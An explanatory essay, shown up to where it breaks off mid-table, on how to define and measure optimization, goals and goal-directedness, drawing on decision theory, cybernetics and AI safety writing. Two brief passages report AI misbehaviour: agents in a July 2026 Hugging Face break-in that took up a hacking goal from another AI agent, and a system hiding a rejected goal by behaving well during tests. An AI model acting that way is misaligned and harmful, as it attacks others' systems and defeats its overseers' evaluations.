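# Optimizers, Goals and Terminal Values: What the Concepts Mean and What They Apply To

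## The question and the concepts it needs

For AI safety researchers and philosophers of agency, optimization means steering some part of the world into a small range of outcomes. In mathematics and engineering, it has the narrower meaning of finding the input that gives a function its lowest or highest value. The wider sense includes people who build houses, programs that win games, and perhaps much else. A goal is whatever the steering tends towards. A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it values for what it leads to.

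None of these words has a settled definition. *Optimization*, a reference page from Dovetail, a research group that studies agents mathematically, describes optimization as something that "steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space". The state-space is the set of all conditions a system could be in. The page also says that researchers do not agree on what optimization is, either formally or intuitively.

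### Three cases that invite the word

People may describe a chess program, natural selection or a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as optimizing. Someone playing against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, cannot predict its twentieth move but can predict with some confidence that it will win. Yudkowsky (2008) generalizes from this in *Optimization*, arguing that it is useful to call a process "optimizing" when knowing its goal helps more in predicting what will happen than knowing its exact inner state and moves. He contrasts this with a billiards table, where nobody can predict where the balls will stop without working through the collisions.

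The ball in the valley resembles the chess program in this respect. It can start anywhere on the slopes and take many paths, and still end at the bottom. Natural selection keeps some chance mutations and discards others. Over a few billion years it has produced rabbits, which nobody would expect to get by shaking a box of atoms.

In each of these cases, many possible beginnings lead to a comparatively narrow range of ends, but the cases differ in almost everything else. Unlike the ball, Deep Blue compares moves by looking at what would follow from them. The online essay *Draft: Introduction to optimization* counts natural selection as optimization, though it points out that natural selection has no centre and no target written down anywhere. Dovetail's page says that agents, unlike a ball, are "trying" to bring about the changes they make. Dovetail itself puts the word in quotation marks,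 which is reasonable because what trying consists of is a large part of the puzzle.

An *optimizing system* is a whole arrangement, including whatever is changing, that tends towards a small set of configurations. Examples are the ball together with the valley, and the chess program together with the board and the opponent. An *optimizer* is an identifiable part of the world that does the optimizing, as distinct from what it acts on. The chess program is an optimizer. The ball and valley form an optimizing system that contains no optimizer, because neither does the optimizing alone. It is also hard to identify which part of nature is the optimizer in natural selection.

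*Agent* is a narrower term still. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses it for an entity that is distinct within a larger system and shows perception, action and goal-directedness. Goal-directedness here is the degree to which pursuing a goal explains what the entity does. A rocket programmed to carry samples home from another planet has sensors and engines, and it is clearly an optimizer. Whether it is also an agent depends on how much goal-directedness an agent must have.

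Whether a system optimizes, what its goal is, and which of its goals are terminal are separate questions. In an example from Yudkowsky, explorers find alien machinery in space with cables made of a superb superconductor. They could infer that something had optimized the cables for carrying current without knowing what the current was for. Knowing a goal also does not settle whether it is terminal. A program that crosses a room to fetch a key may have that goal only because the key opens a door.

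### Outcomes, utilities and policies

Most of the definitions use a few ideas from decision theory and computer science, and one example can illustrate nearly all of them. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) imagine a mouse in the middle of a row of squares. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be to its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not.

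An *outcome* is a way things can turn out, such as cheese or no cheese, a final chess position, or a whole history of events where the order matters. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better without measuring how much better one is than another. Nobody needs to have the ranking in mind. For example, we can rank the ball's positions by height, with the lowest as best, without assuming that the ball prefers any of them.

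A *utility function* says more than a ranking does, because it gives each outcome a number. Numbers become necessary once the results of a choice are uncertain. The *expected utility* of a way of behaving is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU = P(outcome 1) × u(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2) × u(outcome 2) + …

If the mouse has a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and heads towards the cheese with probability 0.8, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that moved at random would have an expected utility of 0.

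Suppose the first mouse is also offered a crumb, which it can have for certain if it gives up on the cheese. It ranks cheese above crumb and crumb above nothing, but this ranking is not enough to determine what it should do. If the crumb is worth 0.5, the mouse should go for the cheese, and if the crumb is worth 0.7, it should take the crumb, even though the ranking is the same in both cases.

The usual justification for working with such numbers is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out for mathematicians new to the field. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four conditions:

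- Any two lotteries are comparable (completeness).
- Preferences do not run in circles (transitivity).
- Small changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals (continuity).
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them alone (independence).

An agent whose preferences meet all four behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

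A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, such as "Go towards the cheese with probability 0.8". A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical setting for choosing policies. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state given only the current state and action, and a *reward*, a number attached to what happens at each step. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple Markov decision process to study a language model. The states are the squares of a grid, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the model where it was.

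Reward is easy to confuse with a goal. Engineers use reward to train a system, but Levine warns that the trained system often does not pursue reward, especially in circumstances that differ from training.

Last, a *causal graph* is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. In the mouse's case, an arrow runs from the position of the cheese to the mouse's move, and arrows run from both of these to whether the mouse eats. An experimenter can also use the graph to predict the effect of an intervention. If there is an arrow from the cheese's position to the mouse's move, shifting the cheese by hand should change the move.

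### The triviality problem

With these tools a definition seems close at hand: a system optimizes if it maximizes a utility function. Unfortunately everything does.

A program can move up, down, left or right on an open grid, and a random number generator chooses each move. It goes up, then left, then up. We then define a utility function that awards one point for "up" at the first step, one for "left" at the second and one for "up" at the third. The program scores 3, while the other 63 of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences score 2 or less. The program has therefore maximized this utility function, although nothing in it was aiming at anything.

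The same construction works for longer sequences and for behaviour that responds to circumstances. For any fixed policy, a utility function can award a point whenever the action taken is the one the policy prescribes, given everything that has happened so far. No other policy can score higher. A simpler version gives every outcome the same number, which makes every policy a maximizer. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The essay accepts that such behaviour maximizes some utility function but disputes what others have concluded from this about advanced AI.

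The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from a set of preferences and shows how to represent them compactly, so it does not show that something that merely moves has preferences in any interesting sense.

MacDermott and colleagues note that any measure of goal-directedness needs some way round this, and they name two. One is to penalize complicated goals. In the grid example, stating the utility function means listing the three moves, which takes as long as listing them without mentioning utility. The supposed goal also gives no way to predict a fourth move.

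AlphaGo is DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) observes that a mechanical description of the network that picks its moves would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. One formal version the paper considers halves a goal's starting credibility for each extra bit needed to describe it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) discusses a definition by Kosoy that relies on a similar preference for simplicity.

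The economist Robin Hanson raised the same worry in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, adding that it does not seem to cause much trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that beliefs about a system's preferences are justified when they lead to predictions in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. That seems right, but it still leaves some dependence on the observer, because what counts as a short description varies with the language and with what the observer already knows. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

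The other solution is to allow only goals about the world outside the system's own actions. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards going left. But if utility may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try, as MacDermott and colleagues point out: one that favours cheese, one that favours no cheese, and one that is indifferent. A mouse with the first would always approach the cheese, and a mouse with the second would always avoid it. The third is compatible with any behaviour, so it doesn't explain what the mouse does. By this test, the always-left mouse has no goal concerning cheese, which is correct.

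The ban is not enough on its own. The randomly driven program finished two squares up and one square left of where it began, and "reach that square" is a goal about the world, so the ban allows it. *Defining optimization*, a companion to Dovetail's page, includes among its hard cases the problem that one can always declare the exact outcome to have been the target. Starting the program from a different square exposes this, because the program will miss the target if it makes the same three moves. The ban therefore has to be combined with evidence from more than one situation, just as the cheese had to be sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

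The ban also has drawbacks. A dancer's goal may be the movement itself. A language model's actions are the text it produces, so the ban rules out the most obvious place to look for its goals. An investigator who then measures the wrong features of the world may miss a goal the model has.

### What a definition has to do

Four tests are reasonable for any proposed definition. It should exclude obvious non-optimizers, such as a bottle cap, even though a bottle cap keeps water within a very small region. It should include obvious optimizers, such as a person building a house or a program winning at chess. It should allow degrees, since on Levine's scale a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being seem to be optimizers to an increasing extent. And people should be able to check in practice whether a given system meets it. *Defining optimization* treats this as a separate demand because a formal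 definition might settle every case in principle without providing a way to decide any particular one.

The first two depend on which cases count as "obvious", and people can disagree about that. Dovetail accepts that the ball in the valley is an optimizing system, though a boring one, and looks for the interesting cases among agents. Others would reject the definition because it includes the ball.

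*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on prior choices about where its boundary lies, which variables count as causes of its actions, what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. If so, two definitions can classify the same system differently without either being factually wrong. The question can still be meaningful. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, and people can measure it once they have agreed on one.

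People who study AI still have a practical reason to want a definition. They think powerful AI is dangerous because it can push its surroundings strongly in some direction, and they want to recognize a system that will do this before anyone runs it. The direction matters as much as the strength. Levine remarks that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. He also cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site. They got that goal from another AI agent, not from any human, so reading the operators' instructions would not have revealed it.

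The natural alternative is to watch what a system does. Arghal and colleagues say that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems, and they describe two known weaknesses of relying on behaviour. A system that keeps failing at a task may have the goal but lack the ability. A system with a goal its makers would reject may behave well during a test because good behaviour serves that goal.

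## Measuring optimization by how small a target is hit

Yudkowsky introduces a way of measuring optimization from its results alone, using a Toyota Corolla as an example. The smaller the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, the more optimization it took to get there. A Corolla contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and almost no other arrangement of them would make a drivable car. The Corolla doesn't have to be the best possible car, because even counting the arrangements that would be faster or safer, those at least as good as the Corolla are a tiny fraction of the total.

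### Counting the outcomes

Yudkowsky set out the measure more fully later in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a preference ordering over the outcomes and a weighting that fixes how much each outcome counts for (mathematicians call such a weighting a measure). If there are finitely many outcomes and they all count equally, the calculation goes like this:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best.
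2. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one reached, including that one.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm.

The result is the *optimization power*, in bits:

OP(x) = −log2 (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ total number of outcomes)

Suppose an optimizer reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the target is 1/4 of the outcomes and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million.

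A low score by itself is weak evidence of optimization. A random draw from the eight outcomes scores about 1.1 bits on average, and 2 or more a quarter of the time. One lucky draw can also score as many bits as a dependable process, which is one reason other definitions are based on robustness to disturbance instead.

The logarithm makes scores add up across independent tasks. An optimizer that hits a quarter of the possibilities in one task and a sixteenth in another has hit 1/64 of the combined possibilities, which scores 2 + 4 = 6 bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a machine that solves a small puzzle for 3 bits gets 6 bits if someone scrambles the puzzle and the machine solves it again, though the machine is no stronger. The commenter suggested calling the running total the optimization *exerted* and reserving "power" for the score expected on one occasion. *Towards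 Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) also uses an average, scoring an action by the mean of its possible outcomes' scores, weighted by each outcome's probability given the action.

### Where the weights come from

The score depends on how outcomes are weighted and grouped, even when the optimizer does exactly the same thing. With eight equally weighted outcomes, reaching the second best scores 2 bits. If the best two have a combined probability of 1/64 by default, it scores 6 bits. If someone lumps the six worse outcomes together as "failure" and weights the resulting three outcomes equally, two of the three are at least as good as the one reached, and the score drops to about 0.58 bits.

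MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel replace counting with a default distribution p, which describes what would happen if nobody acted or if someone took a standard default action:

OP(x) = −log2 (sum of p(y) over every outcome y at least as good as x)

A score of 2 bits now means that the chance of doing at least this well by default was one in four. Grouping outcomes together no longer changes the score, because "failure" has the combined probability of the six outcomes it includes.

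Counting without such a distribution can produce absurd numbers. One of Yudkowsky's commenters gave the example of searching for a program that compresses the human genome. Expanding the search space from all programs under one gigabyte to all programs under ten probably doesn't make the problem any harder, but it adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same winning program, because the larger space contains so many more useless programs.

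Someone still has to choose the default distribution. Yudkowsky points out that people tend to start from human competence rather than random noise. A solution that any person would find seems probable to them, so they credit it with few bits, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. He thinks people said in 2008 that there had been no progress in AI partly because they were comparing programs with what a person finds obvious, and the programs did worse.

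Some readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected to using probabilities in the definition. They argued that someone who knew everything about a system would find none of its results surprising, so nothing would ever be an optimizer. The reply was that the definition depends on how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimizer. Knowing how a chess program works does not make its wins any likelier in a world without it. This answers the objection as stated, but knowledge of the surroundings still matters. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and one reader argued that finding the right default probabilities for such cases is essentially the whole problem. That seems close to the truth, because anyone who could say how likely a taco was in each place, with nobody trying to get one, would already know most of what they needed to say how hard it was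 to get.

### What a ranking leaves out

Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely by default, forcing the switch into the position that saves the world scores 1 bit, the same as making a coin land heads. The score depends only on how unlikely the good outcome was, so the higher stakes of the switch don't raise it.

*How to measure optimisation power* (2012) raises this as a practical problem. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better, and it would be nothing to fear. A commenter replied that the small gain is due to the task. If solutions are worth between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99, then 1 bit is enough to reach 0.99 and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The reply is correct, but it also means that an AI's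 score can't tell us how important the AI is. In an example from the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, an AI wants only to stop a certain coin from landing heads. It exerts only about 1 bit of optimization, even though it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure enclosing a star to capture its energy, to power endless checks that the coin is really gone.

When results are uncertain, the measure can also give a higher average score to an action with lower expected utility. *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), the sequel to their first essay, gives a counterexample with three outcomes that have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and a default probability of 1/3 each. A safe action always produces the middle outcome, and a gamble produces the best or the worst with equal probability. The safe action has an expected utility of 3, while the gamble has 2,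 which is less than the 2.33 expected from doing nothing. But the safe action scores 0.58 bits and the gamble averages 0.79.

### Putting utilities into the formula

Their first attempt at a repair weights each outcome by how much better it is than the worst one, w:

OP(x) = −log2 (A ÷ B)

Here B is the sum of p(y) × (u(y) − u(w)) over all outcomes y, and A is the same sum over only those outcomes at least as good as x. The ratio A/B is the share of the default expected utility, measured above the minimum u(w), that comes from outcomes at least as good as x. Subtracting u(w) and dividing by B make the score independent of the utility function's zero point and unit, which are arbitrary.

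With eight equally likely outcomes worth 0 to 7, the second best scores −log2(13/28), or about 1.1 bits. Adding an imaginary ninth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises that score to almost exactly 2 bits, although nothing that could happen has changed. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reject the formula because of this sensitivity. The added outcome moves the score towards the one given by the ranking alone, because the differences between the real outcomes are tiny compared with a loss of 1,000. Their description of the effect, that it pushes the score arbitrarily low, is therefore wrong.

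The formula also fails at its purpose, which was to score the second best of three outcomes higher when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is nearly as bad as the worst. The worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum, so A and B are equal and the second best scores 0 in both cases.

The sequel approaches the problem from the other end, by asking what any utility-based measure should satisfy. Six of its requirements are precise:

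- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- Adding the same number to all utilities leaves it alone too.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores 0.
- An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- If someone picks between two actions at random, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by their probabilities.

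The seventh requirement is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". They prove that a measure meets the first six only if it is expected utility itself, with the zero point moved to the default level and some choice of unit. For example, if x1 and x2 are two fixed outcomes and x1 is better, the measure could be:

OP = (expected utility after acting − expected utility by default) ÷ (u(x1) − u(x2))

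If the best and worst outcomes fix the unit, the safe action in the gamble example scores 1/6 and the gamble scores −1/12. These scores are sensible, but they add nothing to a comparison of expected utilities. The conflict with the seventh requirement is therefore a judgement and not part of the theorem. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concede that a cleverer choice of unit might still give something interesting, and that utility functions may already be the right measure of optimization.

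Alex Altair had earlier suggested dividing the gain in expected utility by the size of its starting value. This fails the third requirement. An improvement from 1 to 2 scores 1, but if we add 10 to every utility, the same improvement becomes 11 to 12 and scores only about 0.09.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up the sixth requirement, on random mixtures. He starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whatever anybody's goals are, and credits the action with the least disturbance that could have achieved an equally good result. Wasted motion earns nothing. The measure of disturbance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution is from another:

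D(p‖q) = sum of p(x) × log2 (p(x) ÷ q(x)) over all outcomes x

For an action that improves on the default, the score is the smallest D(p‖q) among all distributions q whose expected utility is at least that of the action. When the action makes things worse, a similar term gives a negative score. If heads is the good outcome of a fair coin, raising its probability to 0.9 scores 0.74 bits.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call this proposal interesting and "not obviously weird", but it is strange that guaranteeing heads scores infinitely many bits. This happens because the formula divides by the probability of tails, which is then zero. Yudkowsky's measure gives 1 bit for the same guarantee.

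### Utility as description length

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth (2021) uses coding theory to derive another link between utility and bits. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions, as Morse code uses one symbol for "e" and four for "q". If a model gives outcome x the probability q(x), the best code for that model describes x in −log2 q(x) bits.

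Wentworth turns a utility function into such a model by making better outcomes more probable. In the base-2 version that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use, the model is:

q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes y, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the length of each description:

description length of x = log2 Z − u(x)

Since log2 Z is the same for every outcome, the expected description length is log2 Z minus the expected utility. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore also minimizes the expected length of the world's description in this code.

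Wentworth's example is a builder turning lumber into a house. To put numbers on it, suppose a finished house has utility 2, a bare frame has 1, and a pile of lumber in either of two places has 0. Raising 2 to the power of each utility and adding the results gives Z = 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8. The model's probabilities are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so describing the four states takes 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Building the house shortens the description from 3 bits to 1.

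The expected description length is also the sum of the outcome's entropy (how unpredictable it is) and the divergence between the actual distribution of outcomes and the model. Maximizing utility therefore amounts to making the world resemble the model if the entropy is fixed, but imitating the model is not the best policy if the entropy can change. For example, a builder who matched the model's probabilities would average 1.75 bits, while one who always finished the house would average 1 bit.

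The equivalence is exact, but it still doesn't provide a fixed scale. If we double all the utilities, the preferences stay the same, but the gap between lumber and house grows from 2 bits to 4. As MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel observe, the extra bits are units of utility.

### Power and effort

None of these formulas includes time, number of attempts or resources used. A commenter under Yudkowsky's first essay complained that the best algorithm by this standard would usually be exhaustive search, which tries everything and keeps the best result. In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, one side pointed out that the score depends on the outcome a system actually produces. An AI that will be smashed unless it delivers within a year scores nothing if it is still searching when the year ends. The other side replied that the same search would then have different scores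 after ten minutes and ten years. Both are right if the score describes a particular system, with its hardware and deadline, rather than an algorithm in the abstract.

In a harder case for this measure, two tasks each require printing ten million bits. In one, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. In the other, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Only two strings out of 2^10,000,000 satisfy the first condition, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings satisfy the second, so success scores less, even though writing a song is much harder than the first task, which takes only a few lines of code.

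Yudkowsky answered that alternating bits look easy because people see the pattern without noticing any effort. For a searcher that could only test random strings for a pass or fail, the alternating string would be the harder one to find. He considers optimization power the simpler notion, and thinks that explaining how impressive a feat seems to people requires both that notion and facts about how people search.

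A later reader of the essay put the distinction in terms of power and effort. Power is what other people can observe in a system's effects without considering how it works. Effort is how much work the search takes, which depends heavily on who or what is searching. A comment on Wentworth's essay gives a physical example. A wall has ten rows of ten holes, and three people each want to place ten heavy rocks in it. One wants them along the bottom row, one up the left-hand column, and one along the top row. Each wants one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, which is 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth replied that energy matters because people could have used it for something else, so a full description of the outcome should include the energy left over. The measure would then account for some of the resources used, provided that the preference ordering covers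 them.

Yudkowsky considered effort separately, in order to define intelligence. He proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used, so that evolution, which used billions of years and millions of species, would rank as less intelligent than human engineers. Hanson objected that simply dividing made little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky largely conceded the point and called the division "handwaving". Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computation. He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which we can compare two minds that had the same resources but cannot always compare others.

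Even setting resources aside, optimization power differs from intelligence. One commenter observed that a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimization power than Einstein.

### What the measure takes for granted

Bits measure how much optimization has happened but don't define optimization. Dovetail's page *Order-theoretic optimization* gives a simpler definition, which uses only an ordering of states and the ordering of moments in time. A system optimizes if its state moves up the ordering of states as time passes, so the ball in the valley counts as optimizing. An ordering alone can't determine which of two changes is the stronger optimization, so the page adds a probability measure or a utility function to compare them.

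The ordering has to be consistent. Yudkowsky mentions that in evolution, one variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. A population going through this cycle is not moving up any ranking, so by his account it is not optimizing.

But the measure doesn't specify which preference ordering to use. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, an ordering that ranks that sequence highest gives the result a score of 30 bits. This is the triviality problem again, and Yudkowsky's remedy is the same: assuming an optimizer must improve predictions by more than the information needed to state the assumption. Specifying the sequence that the coin supposedly prefers takes 30 bits, which only equals the score, so the assumption fails this test.

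Yudkowsky also says that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter showed that this inference needs a further assumption about which outcomes optimizers produce. If we knew that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against there being one, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

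The default distribution has a similar gap. It describes the world without the optimizer, so whoever specifies it must already have decided which part of the world to leave out. Once that choice is made and the preferences are known, the measure can grade the optimizer's results, but it provides no way to find an optimizer.

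## Systems that return to a target after a disturbance

A dependable process differs from a lucky coin toss in that it can recover when someone interferes. Builders who find half a wall missing in the morning rebuild it, but a coin that someone turns over stays that way. People proposed defining purpose by this kind of recovery long before AI safety research began.

### Purpose as negative feedback

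In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to give purpose a place in science without assuming that the future affects the present. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

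The paper calls behaviour purposeful if people can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because its movement doesn't lead to any particular final condition. The most important kind of purposeful behaviour works by *negative feedback*, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the object does next in a way that reduces the gap.

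The thermostat is the usual example. Suppose someone sets a heating and cooling system to 20°C, and every minute the system halves the difference between the room's temperature and the target. An open window lets the room fall to 17°C. After someone shuts the window, the room warms to 18.5°C in one minute, 19.25°C in two and about 19.6°C in three. The system needs no information about the window, and the same rule would cool the room if guests had warmed it to 23°C.

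Feedback that is too strong drives the system further from its target. If the system applied 2.2 times the necessary change, a room at 17°C would go to 23.6°C, then 15.7°C, then 25.2°C. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same growing swings in a machine that chases a moving light. They compare the machine to patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

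Some purposeful movements can't be corrected along the way. A frog's strike at a fly is probably too fast for correction, so it depends on what the frog saw before it moved. Other behaviour involves prediction as well as feedback. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, while an amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to most of this. He pointed out that the 1943 paper counts any change of a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object would be behaving if others moved around it. More seriously, he doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. This doubt is hard to dismiss in the case of the thermostat. We say that its goal is a room at 20°C, but its behaviour fits the goal of a sensor at 20°C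 equally well. If someone held a candle to the sensor, the system would chill the room, which favours the second description. We prefer the first because people buy thermostats to control the temperature of a room.

Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, answered Taylor with the example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls guided it instead of a driver. Replacing the driver would make little difference to predicting where the car will go, but that doesn't settle whose purpose the car is serving. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that cybernetic accounts fail on this point because a goal has to originate in an agent. A machine's purpose comes from the people who make or use it, while an organism's activity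 is directed at its own growth, survival and reproduction.

The best-known objection in this debate concerns goals that do not exist. People have searched for the fountain of youth, surely with a purpose. The 1943 paper says signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time, but a fountain that doesn't exist gives off no signals, and nobody can end up in any spatial relation to it.

A similar puzzle arises for goals that do not exist yet. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* says that a Newtonian scientist finds it mystical that a future state could influence the present. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* replies that people who pursue a clear goal are guided by past experience, not by a future event. This reply works for the thermostat, whose setting exists now even if the room never reaches 20°C, and for the fountain, since the searchers had heard stories about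 it. However, it places the goal inside the searcher, while the 1943 paper had proposed to study only an object's inputs and outputs. Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, accordingly thinks that the objections of Taylor and other critics apply mainly to this "black box" approach and that the idea of feedback survives them.

### Persistence, plasticity and the pendulum

The philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directed systems by two features, without mentioning signals from the goal. A system has *plasticity* if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. It has *persistence* if, when a disturbance would take it away from that end, changes elsewhere in the system make up for it. The thermostat has both features.

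A pendulum seems to have some features of a goal-directed system. It comes to rest at its lowest point wherever we release it, and a push only delays this. Bedau observes in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that we can easily tell that a woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed and a pendulum returning to rest isn't. He calls the difficulty of explaining this difference the "equilibrium problem".

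Nagel responded by requiring that the disturbance and the compensation involve independent variables. A pendulum's distance from the centre determines how strongly gravity pulls it back, so nobody can change one without changing the other. The weather and a furnace are independent, because the furnace can run on a hot day or stay off on a cold one. But connecting a thermostat removes some of this independence, since the room's temperature then determines whether the furnace runs. We have to say that the two *would* be independent if the parts were connected differently. That may well be right, but it is a fact about how the system works, and we couldn't learn it by watching the system recover.

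### Flint's definition

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, lets such cases in and then grades them. His definition uses the following ideas:

- The *configuration space* contains all the arrangements the system could be in.
- The *basin of attraction* contains the arrangements from which the system tends towards its target.
- The *target set* is a smaller set of arrangements within the basin.
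- *Continued convergence* means that the system still tends towards the same target set after something disturbs it on the way.

Flint calls a system an optimizing system if it tends towards a target set of arrangements from any starting point in a larger set, called its basin, and keeps doing so when disturbed. He imagines a sealed chamber with builders, food, materials, a power source and a blueprint. Left alone, its contents tend towards an arrangement that includes a finished house. If someone removes some walls, the builders replace them. But no house appears if someone scrambles the chamber's atoms until no builders remain, because the system has then left its basin.

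The system includes the builders as well as the bricks, so the definition doesn't require separating an optimizer from what it acts on. It also doesn't require a default distribution, because Flint asks only whether the system would reach the same target from a different starting state.

One reviewer of the essay pointed out that the last part of the definition is redundant. A disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin just moves it to another starting point in the basin, which the definition already covers. The reviewer added that mathematicians have long studied such target sets as *attractors*. Both points are fair, and Flint acknowledges the connection to attractors. Mentioning disturbances still helps investigators know what to try.

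Flint compares optimizing systems along three dimensions. One is *robustness*, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another part of the road, but probably not if someone alters critical parts of its computer's memory.

*Duality* is the extent to which we can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot moving a vase is highly dual, while a growing tree is not. Small changes to the robot can disable it, even though it can handle large changes to the vase, which suggests that we could find the optimizer by looking for the fragile part. Wentworth objected that a well-built AI might keep working when one of its servers failed, and would still be the optimizer. Flint agreed, so fragility can help locate the optimizer but can't define it.

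A system is *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few bits of the robot's memory can make it put the vase somewhere else. No such change will make a ball roll to a different place in a valley. The tree is in between, because giving it differently shaped leaves would require changing the DNA in every cell.

A commenter applied this to the thermostat, which we can retarget by turning the dial or tampering with the sensor. For example, if the sensor reads three degrees too low, a thermostat set to 20°C will hold the room at 23°C. Tampering with the furnace is much less likely to produce a new target. The commenter suggested that agents in general may be easier to retarget through what they sense than through the parts they act with.

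### Disturbing a program while it runs

Flint's first example is a short program that calculates the square root of 2 by minimizing a function:

f(x) = (x² − 2)²

The function is zero when x is √2 or −√2 and positive everywhere else. Its slope, or gradient, is:

gradient = 4x(x² − 2)

At each step the program moves its current estimate a little way downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 × gradient

The program stops when the gradient is within 0.00000001 of zero. Starting from x = 1, the gradient is 4 × 1 × (1 − 2) = −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. After 100 steps the estimate is about 1.29, and after roughly 1,300 steps the program stops at 1.41421356.

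Suppose that at step 100 someone uses a debugger to replace 1.29 with 5. The gradient there is 4 × 5 × (25 − 2) = 460, so the next estimate is 5 − 0.46 = 4.54. The one after that is about 4.20. A hundred steps after the interference the estimate is 1.56, and after 500 it is 1.4144. The program recovers without any instructions for dealing with interference, because every step starts from whatever the current estimate is. Most software doesn't recover this way. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using, for example, would typically produce a wrong answer or a crash.

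Flint says that the first estimate can be any number whatsoever, but that isn't true of this program. Other values have quite different results:

| Value written into x | What happens next |
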